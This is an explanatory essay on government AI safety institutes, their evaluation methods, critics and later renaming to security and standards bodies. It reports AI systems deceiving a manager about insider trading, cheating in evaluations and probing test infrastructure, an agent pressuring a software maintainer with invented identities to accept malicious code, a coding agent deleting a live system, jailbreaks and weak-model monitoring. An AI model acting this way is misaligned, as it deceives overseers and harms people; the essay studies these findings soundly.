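# Why government AI safety institutes put evaluation first, and how they later changed

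## What the institutes are and what they mean by an evaluation

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies and tests advanced AI for safety, usually without the power to regulate it. The United Kingdom launched the first on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three put evaluations, meaning structured tests of AI systems, at the centre of their work. The British and American bodies were later renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some of their aims changed at the same time.

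### From a taskforce to an institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, "frontier" meaning the most advanced systems of the day. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had only one AI researcher in June 2023. In November 2023, the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it was making the taskforce permanent and that the new institute would test new models before and after release.

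The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: to develop and run evaluations, to drive foundational research on AI safety, and to help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. Ministers also wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. It therefore could not legally force a company to hand over a model, and its testing depended on access that the leading developers had pledged to give.

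In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The American institute was within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one was within an agency of the economy ministry. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, is a different kind of body because it enforces a law as well as doing some of the same testing.

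The institutes' budgets varied widely. The US institute had \$10 million and about a dozen staff. Canada, whose institute was still taking shape, had promised C\$50 million, and Japan's figure was unclear. Araujo and colleagues put the UK's budget at £100 million until 2030. That is probably too low, because the UK government had promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

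The three institutes were also at very different stages. By October 2024 only the UK institute had published significant work on actual evaluations, so almost all the early evidence of what an institute's evaluation looks like is British. The US institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

### Techniques and areas

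AISI set out its method on 9 February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which defines evaluation as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system using a range of different techniques". Three months earlier, the founding paper had defined it more broadly, to include a system's behaviour and its safeguards (the measures meant to stop people misusing it) as well as its capabilities. The institute's own examples show that it used the broader definition in practice.

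The paper names four techniques, which range roughly from quick and shallow to slow and informative. The first is automated question sets. Evaluators write a few hundred questions on a subject such as laboratory biology, put them to a model and score the answers, often using a second model that follows a marking guide written by experts. This gives a quick measure of the model's ability in the subject and shows where closer testing would be useful. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims based on such tests alone, since they do not reflect how people use a model.

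Agent tests give a task to an AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a chain of steps by itself. The software that connects the model to its tools is called a scaffold. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from computer-security training in which the player must find a short string of text hidden in a target system. Finding the string shows that the player completed the earlier steps, and a computer can check the answer.

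In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. They can follow up on anything odd, which a question set doesn't allow, but their time is expensive and they usually try each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with an AI system's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Of the four techniques, only this one measures what a model adds to a person's abilities. It is also the hardest to run, because the task must resemble a harmful one closely enough to be informative without being harmful itself.

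AISI arranged these techniques in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a week or two, including reporting. A worrying or surprising result leads to manual work, and a serious one leads to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute described the scheme as an ideal it had yet to reach, and it left open how far quick tests can replace slower ones. This matters because if a quick test misses a capability, the institute won't run the slower test that would have found it.

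As for what to test, the February paper lists four areas:

- misuse, with chemical, biological and cyber-attack capabilities at the front;
- societal impacts, meaning the effects of AI on individuals and on society;
- autonomous systems, including whether a model can copy itself across the internet, deceive people or build more capable models;
- safeguards, and how well they stand up to attempts to get round them.

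The institute could not test every model on the market, so it chose models by estimated risk, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

### Ability, tendency, safeguards and safety

Readers of an evaluation result can easily confuse four questions: whether the model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and whether it is safe. The institute has published partial answers to the first three, but it has declined from the start to give a verdict on the fourth. In February 2024 AISI wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it bore no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology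 officer, likewise wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates".

Part of the reason is that success at a task proves a model can do it, but failure is only weak evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, better tools or some extra training might bring the ability out. The UK government accepted in the founding paper that evaluations may not find the limits of what a system can do. The other part is that many risks, as AISI noted in May 2024, come from the setting in which people deploy a model, and no test of the model by itself can measure that.

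The microbiology figure in the February paper comes from a test of ability. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over those two years.

The 60% figure leaves out most of what a government would want to know about harm. Building a weapon also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and intent, none of which a written test measures. AISI gave no human score on the same questions, so 60% might be what a good student would get or what a professor would. The figure also doesn't show whether a person with a search engine would have done just as well. Elsewhere in the paper, AISI reported that search and language models often gave users much the same information. The models were sometimes better at coaching and troubleshooting, but they were also wrong often enough that they might set a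 novice back.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an uplift study in which the institute compared non-experts who used frontier models with non-experts who had only the internet. Both groups had to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. The group with the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is much more direct evidence about harm than any score on a question set, though the study assessed only written protocols.

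The trading test in the February paper instead measures whether a model will trade illegally and deceive its manager about it. The safety lab Apollo Research built a text-only simulation in which a language model managed a share portfolio for an invented company and had tools for trading and sending email. The researchers made the model aware that insider trading is illegal. One simulated employee then messaged it to warn that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a merger that would soon sharply raise a stock's price. The model acted on the tip 70% of the time. When its simulated manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently denied it, after reasoning in favour of the denial in a private notepad that the researchers had given it.

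The 70% figure measures a tendency. The model had a trading tool, so the researchers already knew it could place a trade. They counted how often it placed the illegal one when it had a lawful alternative and no instruction to break the law. METR, another evaluation group, tested ability when it told an agent to steal a student's login details and observed how far it got. The agent researched the student and drafted an email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from.

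How a model tends to behave depends as much on the situation as on the model. Apollo's researchers chose the pressure, the tip and the wording, and a gentler message about the company's finances might well have changed the figure. AISI presented the work as a demonstration of a single example and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in real deployments. Estimating that would require many scenarios that resembled actual use. AISI has continued this kind of testing, and in April 2026 it published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

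The same paper also describes a test of career advice, unrelated to weapons or loss of control. The institute's staff invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing the teenager's friend, recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. For one with the same interests but less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time, up from 4%. This too is a tendency, and the potential harm is an ordinary one, a difference in lifetime earnings. The test suggests that the institute at first meant to cover the full range of work its launch announcement had promised, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

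### The results of May 2024

The institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. AISI (2024) tested five language models already in public use and identified them only by colour. This time, human experts also answered some of the more than 600 biology and chemistry questions for comparison. The experts had doctorates or relevant work experience, and they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The comparison was weak in places, since only three experts covered advanced chemistry.

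The models were weaker at carrying out tasks. In capture-the-flag challenges, the most capable solved more than half of the high-school-level problems but made little progress on the university-level ones. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. Neither completed any of the long tasks, which could take a person more than four hours.

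The models did worst on safeguards. To test these, the institute's researchers wrote fairly basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. With five attempts per question, the jailbreaks got every model tested to comply at least once with almost every harmful question. Even without a jailbreak, one model complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful questions. The researchers also checked whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, since one that produces nonsense is less of a concern. They found that accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects did not fall substantially. AISI added that its results, good or bad, gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

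According to the progress report that came out the same day, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, planned to open an office in San Francisco, and had a new partnership with its Canadian counterpart. It also confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before the developer deployed it, but did not name the model.

Ten days earlier, the institute had released its testing software, Inspect, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use it, from a start-up to a foreign government. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes Inspect as a software library that testers can use to examine a particular capability of a model and produce a score. According to Ilott and Leung, by the institute's first anniversary other governments and some of the leading developers were using Inspect, and the institute had evaluated 16 models.

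The scores from 2024 are now out of date. AISI found that by mid-2025 the best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time. Some safeguards had also improved. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

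Cyber capabilities advanced the most. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. It also took over an entire simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* pointed out that this network had no active defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports on a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures ability but doesn't show how the publicly released versions would respond to the same request.

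## The argument for testing first, and the objections to it

The UK institute put testing at the centre of its work even though a test cannot certify a model as safe. Its reasons appear in three texts: the founding paper of November 2023, the February 2024 paper on evaluations and the first-anniversary post of November 2024. The institute did not set out these reasons as a formal argument, so the numbering below is a reconstruction.

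1. Governments cannot make good policy on a technology they understand poorly.
2. Developers' own tests follow no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify them.
3. Some tests need secret knowledge that only states hold.
4. Measurement gives early warning of danger, and governments and companies will act on the warning.

On this argument, a state should first build the capacity to test. In the founding paper, the UK government wrote that people's ability to develop powerful systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe, and that "the first step is to better understand" the capabilities and risks. That concern would equally support working first on making the systems safe. Ministers chose to start with understanding because they wanted it to inform regulation.

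### Whether testing models gives the right understanding

Critics dispute that testing models in a laboratory is the way for governments to understand advanced AI, though hardly anyone denies that governments understood it poorly in 2023. The fullest early statement of this objection is *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. The institute's researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and concluded that the tests have some value for exploring what models can do but cannot establish that products are safe in real conditions.

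One objection is that developers can game tests, either by training a model on the test questions or by choosing tests it does well on. This is a serious problem for public benchmarks and companies' own results. It is less serious for a government body that picks its own tests and keeps them confidential, so it arguably helps the case for an institute. Another objection is that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features, so results for the version tested may reveal little about the version the public gets.

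The most basic reason is that testers often can't predict where a model will be used. Engineers who test a car engine know roughly how people will drive the car, but a general-purpose model may end up in a tutoring app or a hospital. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The paper describes a gap in monitoring between the laboratory and real deployment, where a model is used with old software and by hurried operators that no tester had included.

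AISI had conceded much of this by May 2024. Another reply is that imperfect tests are better than none. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that "even bad evaluations give some information", especially to people who understand what the test measured. How much the objection matters probably depends on the harm. A model that can break into a company's network by itself is worrying whatever product it is part of, but when the worry is biased advice or a careless agent, testing the bare model misses most of what matters.

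### Access and independence

The second premise is about trust. When the institute opened, most evaluations took place inside the leading AI companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers some independent support for involving the state. It compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies do more of the work where information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, risks are uncertain and third parties could suffer serious harm. In aviation, for example, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do most of this under public oversight. The paper placed the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI closer to aviation than to radio devices. It describes who audits what but does not measure which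 regimes work best.

The UK institute can check only what a company lets it see. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access it requested. Even testers who got access could usually only send prompts to the model and could not see its training data.

Access then improved, and that November Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. But access was still voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI's refusal can't have lasted, since by December the institute had published results for GPT-6.2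 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off.

Some critics conclude that a body in this position is not independent. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, makes this case about the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. Alfour writes that insiders at such organisations fear losing access if they criticise a company in public, and that many of their staff came from the companies they test. Commenters on the essay replied that financial regulators also recruit from banks, because few other people have the expertise.

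Araujo and colleagues describe a related worry, regulatory capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees. They add that a friendly voluntary arrangement may weaken support for binding rules. They suggest increasing transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they also see a case for putting technical experts and legal powers in the same body.

The institute's published work is some evidence against capture. The institute has repeatedly reported that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested, which reflects badly on developers. It usually did not name the models in its early reports, which spared individual companies embarrassment, but in 2026 it began to name models in some of its least flattering findings.

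### Secret knowledge

Critics have said the least about the third premise. The founding paper's example is national security, where an evaluator may need very sensitive knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. A company's biologists can tell whether a model's advice is correct, but they may not know which correct advice a weapons programme would be missing.

The premise applies to only some of the institute's work, since nobody needs state secrets to test a model's career advice or its ability to fix software. Stein and colleagues would leave many tests to private evaluators under public oversight, particularly black-box tests, which examine only the model's answers. They would have public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to the model's internals. Secrecy also has a drawback, because an institute that keeps its methods confidential asks the public to trust it, much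 as the companies had asked governments to trust them.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that if each new institute runs the same general tests, the later ones will add less and less, and that some of the institutes' work on standards may repeat what existing international bodies do. They propose that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, might work on the governance of computing power because of their roles in making chips. But they point out that some redundancy is useful as a further line of defence. A state that won't share what it knows about weapons also has a reason to repeat a test itself.

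### Whether anyone acts on a warning

In the founding paper, evaluations were meant to serve as an early warning system, with companies "taking action where governments identify potential risks". A year later, Ilott and Leung wrote that the results gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Neither text describes anything that would require a company or a minister to act.

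The Ada Lovelace Institute considered this the central problem. It compared the arrangement to one in which a drug company sets the standards for testing its own drugs and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to let the government's AI safety institute compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to let both that institute and sector regulators block a release. Companies would have to comply to sell to a market of nearly 70 million people. Such a system would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that a levy on industry might have to pay for it.

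By November 2024 the government planned to give the institute a statutory footing, but the refusals Kelly reported almost two years later suggest companies could still say no. The American arrangement was also voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it as of September.

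Alfour goes further and writes that, to the author's knowledge, no company has ever had to block, postpone or constrain a model because of an outside evaluation. Three events in 2026 are relevant to that claim.

In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The request followed an executive order that called on some companies to voluntarily submit new models for review.

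In September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to the company's own researchers, who were worried about unauthorised behaviour in a model that had become more persistent. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that in November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections against hacking. Anthropic also announced the delay as its own decision.

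A government has now constrained a release while reviewing the model, so the claim that this never happens is out of date. Alfour's narrower point has held up better, since none of the reports on the three cases said that an outside evaluator's finding stopped the model. The June case also shows that a government can slow a release without a statute, at least when the company cooperates.

Alfour's other main argument is that companies should bear the burden of proof. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and Alfour thinks this alone should oblige companies to show that their research is safe. Under a testing regime, companies can continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The institute refuses to call any model safe, but a company can still release one after the tests find no problems, which strengthens Alfour's argument.

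Commenters on the essay answered that the burden of proof was already on the public. Where no law restricts a technology, anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade legislators, and evaluators did not create that situation. One commenter compared AI to medicines in the United States, where companies could once sell what they liked. They did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. Legislators also find it easier to require a test that already exists. The commenters named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as relevant laws that have already passed, and one commenter credited evaluators with helping to get such laws passed.

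This seems a good answer to the claim that testing shifted the burden. It is a weaker answer to Alfour's further complaint that testing drew money and talent away from campaigning for stricter law. That complaint is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the people doing the testing would otherwise have achieved. Another commenter, sympathetic to Alfour, noted that reassuring results can also do harm, because an official who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may stop paying attention.

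Other critics think the institutes do too much. Araujo and colleagues report that interest groups, especially in the United States, see a focus on safety as a threat to innovation and to the country's position against China, a complaint the US government later took up. The UK government's answer in 2023 was that safer systems would lead to wider adoption. A simpler reply is that testing places fairly little burden on developers, because it is voluntary and the institutes lack the power to block a release, which is the weakness that troubles the Ada Lovelace Institute.

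### Three meanings of "evaluation shop"

Much of this criticism amounts to the claim that the institutes ended up testing models and doing little else. That could mean that they test for too few kinds of risk, have too little power to act, or do too little work on solutions, and the evidence is different for each.

The charge of narrowness is partly fair. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that existing tests were especially poor at assessing effects on minority communities, and the UK institute did prioritise weapons and cyber-attacks. It also kept studying more ordinary harms. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. In its experiment on political questions, chatbots improved people's knowledge almost exactly as much as ordinary internet search did. But bias, which the founding paper had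 listed as a priority, is missing from the three societal topics in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their order of priorities, so that outsiders can see what they have postponed and why.

Nobody disputes that the institute lacked power. The ministers who set it up decided this, and the institute could not have reversed their decision.

The early papers show that the institute did not think tests were enough. The founding paper warned that "system evaluations alone are not sufficient" and that there might be fundamental limits to what they can assess. It promised research on new approaches to safer AI where others were neglecting this work. In February 2024 AISI announced work on explaining how models function, on changing their behaviour and on alignment, which means making AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions. That month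 Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Geoffrey Irving, who had led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, would become a research director.

One of the institute's first demonstrations tested a possible solution, which was to have a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one. If this worked reliably, people could use it to oversee AI that outperforms them. Redwood Research, a safety lab, had a strong model write code with deliberate security flaws and asked a weaker model to find them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

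The charge is more accurate as a description of what the institute did in its first year. When Ilott and Leung listed its achievements in November 2024, they gave most space to tests, international agreements and tools for testing. The institute had called for research partners on safeguards and on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a specified setting. Only some of that work would make a model safer rather than show how safe it is. Large-scale funding of alignment research came later.

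### What the tests delivered

The institute's stated mission in 2023 was to "minimise surprise", so it is fair to judge its testing by whether it achieved this. The institute studied 16 models in its first year and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report is useful mainly for its comparisons over time, which no single test could provide.

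In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning those suited to someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later the best averaged 50%, and AISI had seen a model complete an expert-level task for the first time. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish by themselves was doubling roughly every eight months. Every frontier model AISI tested could give better advice than human experts on failed biology and chemistry experiments. On simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60%, although models still struggled with the later steps.

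The institute found that more capable models were barely more resistant to attack than weaker ones. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a government can't assume that safeguards will improve as models do. The institute also cited outside estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, before it becomes much harder to contain.

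The warning about cyber-attacks was right about the direction of change but less useful for predicting its timing. AISI reported in December 2025 that models still struggled with realistic, multi-step attacks. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network. AISI had said that its report was not a forecast and that it might be underestimating what models could do. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the software around a model had raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points.

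Early warning also depends on scores measuring what they appear to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task rules out or was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In its cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts to cheat, and the institute thinks it probably missed some.

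In one case the institute's staff accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Asking the models about their conduct did not help much, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the cheating.

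Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would tend to produce false alarms. A model that deliberately underperforms would instead hide a danger. AISI had searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs of this underperformance and found none, though it acknowledged that its methods could have missed some. For now, AISI relies on people to read the records of its published capability tests, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. This checking takes time, and companies are releasing models faster. The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form: the warning may still come, but either later or with less confidence.

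Testing can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cyber challenge that staff ran 122 times with several models. To measure the models' full ability, staff had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

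Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the institute had never seen such behaviour so clearly outside a simulation. The government had founded the institute to make this sort of discovery. But the institute was also partly responsible for the behaviour, since some of the tasks were misconfigured and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It has since begun to build tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

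## From safety to security, standards and measurement

Between February and December 2025, the UK institute, the US institute and the international network of institutes dropped "safety" from their names. In 2023 and 2024 they had used the word for almost any serious harm from an AI system, intended or not, including a terrorist getting help from a chatbot, a model escaping its operators' control, and a model giving poorer teenagers worse career advice. Security mainly concerns people who use AI to attack others or who attack the AI system itself. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* also treats safety as the slightly wider term, one that includes chatbot misinformation and effects on society.

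A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test. In American AI policy, standards are voluntary for companies. Measurement means producing results that other people can reproduce and compare. It can apply to a model's skill at hacking or at French, so the term doesn't imply danger.

### The UK institute becomes a security institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

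Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is roughly true of where most of the effort had gone, but bias had also been an early priority. In a letter to a select committee chair, published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle explained that others were dealing with bias and free speech.

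Freedom of speech had never been one of the institute's four areas of testing, so giving it up required no change to that testing. The phrase may have been meant to reassure people, particularly in Washington, who associated AI safety with censorship.

The institute took on new work by setting up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also agreed to work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

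The release did not mention loss of control over AI, but the institute did not drop the subject. In May 2025 the trade association techUK described an agenda that still included models' autonomous behaviour, widespread disruption to society and the manipulation of people's opinions (techUK, 2025). None of these needs a human adversary, so the institute was using "security" more broadly than usual. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, therefore overstates the change in writing that the renaming excluded broader societal harms as well as bias. Rost's other criticism, that the change in the institute's scope was a political decision rather than a technical one, is harder to rebut.

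The same release announced an agreement between the UK and Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. A separate government unit negotiated the agreement, but the government now wanted Anthropic as a commercial partner as well as a source of models to test.

### The US institute before and after June 2025

The US institute's strategic vision, from May 2024, started from the premises that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute planned to advance that science, spread safe practices and support other organisations working on AI safety. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on joint research and access to major new models before and after release.

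President Trump revoked the previous administration's main orders on AI in January 2025, which left the institute's future in doubt. On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

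The duties listed next were clearer. The centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations. These evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bias is not among the examples. Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable", but dangers that a test can already show seem to take priority over those that experts expect from later systems.

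Other duties had more to do with competition. The centre would assess foreign AI systems, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors (hidden ways in) or furthered a foreign government's influence. Abroad, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and try to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre has to look for faults in American companies' models at home while defending the same companies' interests overseas. The 2024 vision had presented safety as a condition of getting the benefits of AI, whereas the 2025 statement presented testing as a way to serve national security and American industry.

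The centre continued testing models, and on 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the May agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed.

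Some of this work led to fixes as well as scores. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had expanded its work with the American and British institutes to include attacks on its AI agents, and that the American institute had helped it learn about two new vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities so that a company can fix them fits under either "safety" or "security".

### Chinese models and the American centre's later work

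The US centre has acted on its new duty to assess foreign systems. In 2026 it evaluated two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and in July it tested a third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the UK institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for letting anyone download it.

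The testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. On average the model reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. They also gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

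These results serve both of the centre's purposes. The Commerce Department learns that Chinese developers are behind, and a company with weak defences learns that a model it may soon face can sometimes take over a whole network, since Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The report gives the gap with American models in its opening summary and the completed attack near the end. A body mainly concerned with early warning might well have reversed the order.

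The centre has also done much of the work its name describes. In early 2026 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, it became involved in evaluating AI that agencies want to use. In 2024 NIST had formed a consortium of companies, universities and other groups under the name AI Safety Institute Consortium. In 2026 NIST described the consortium's focus as "AI innovation and adoption", although its six task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

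In autumn 2026 the centre got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name is a poor guide to the centre's work. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

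Events have meanwhile widened what counts as a demonstrable risk. In October 2026 the centre and two federal security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction. In 2023 people would have called this a loss-of-control problem and treated it as a safety issue.

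The centre's position has become less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre still had a budget of \$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days in April and the next a few months later, and the head of NIST was filling in. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It still publishes guidance on how to test models, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on uplift studies, which appeared on 24 November.

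Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had already reported a plan to move three senior officials there, under the president's science and cyber-security advisers. Some critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and softened findings would be difficult to detect without published reports.

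### The network turns to measurement

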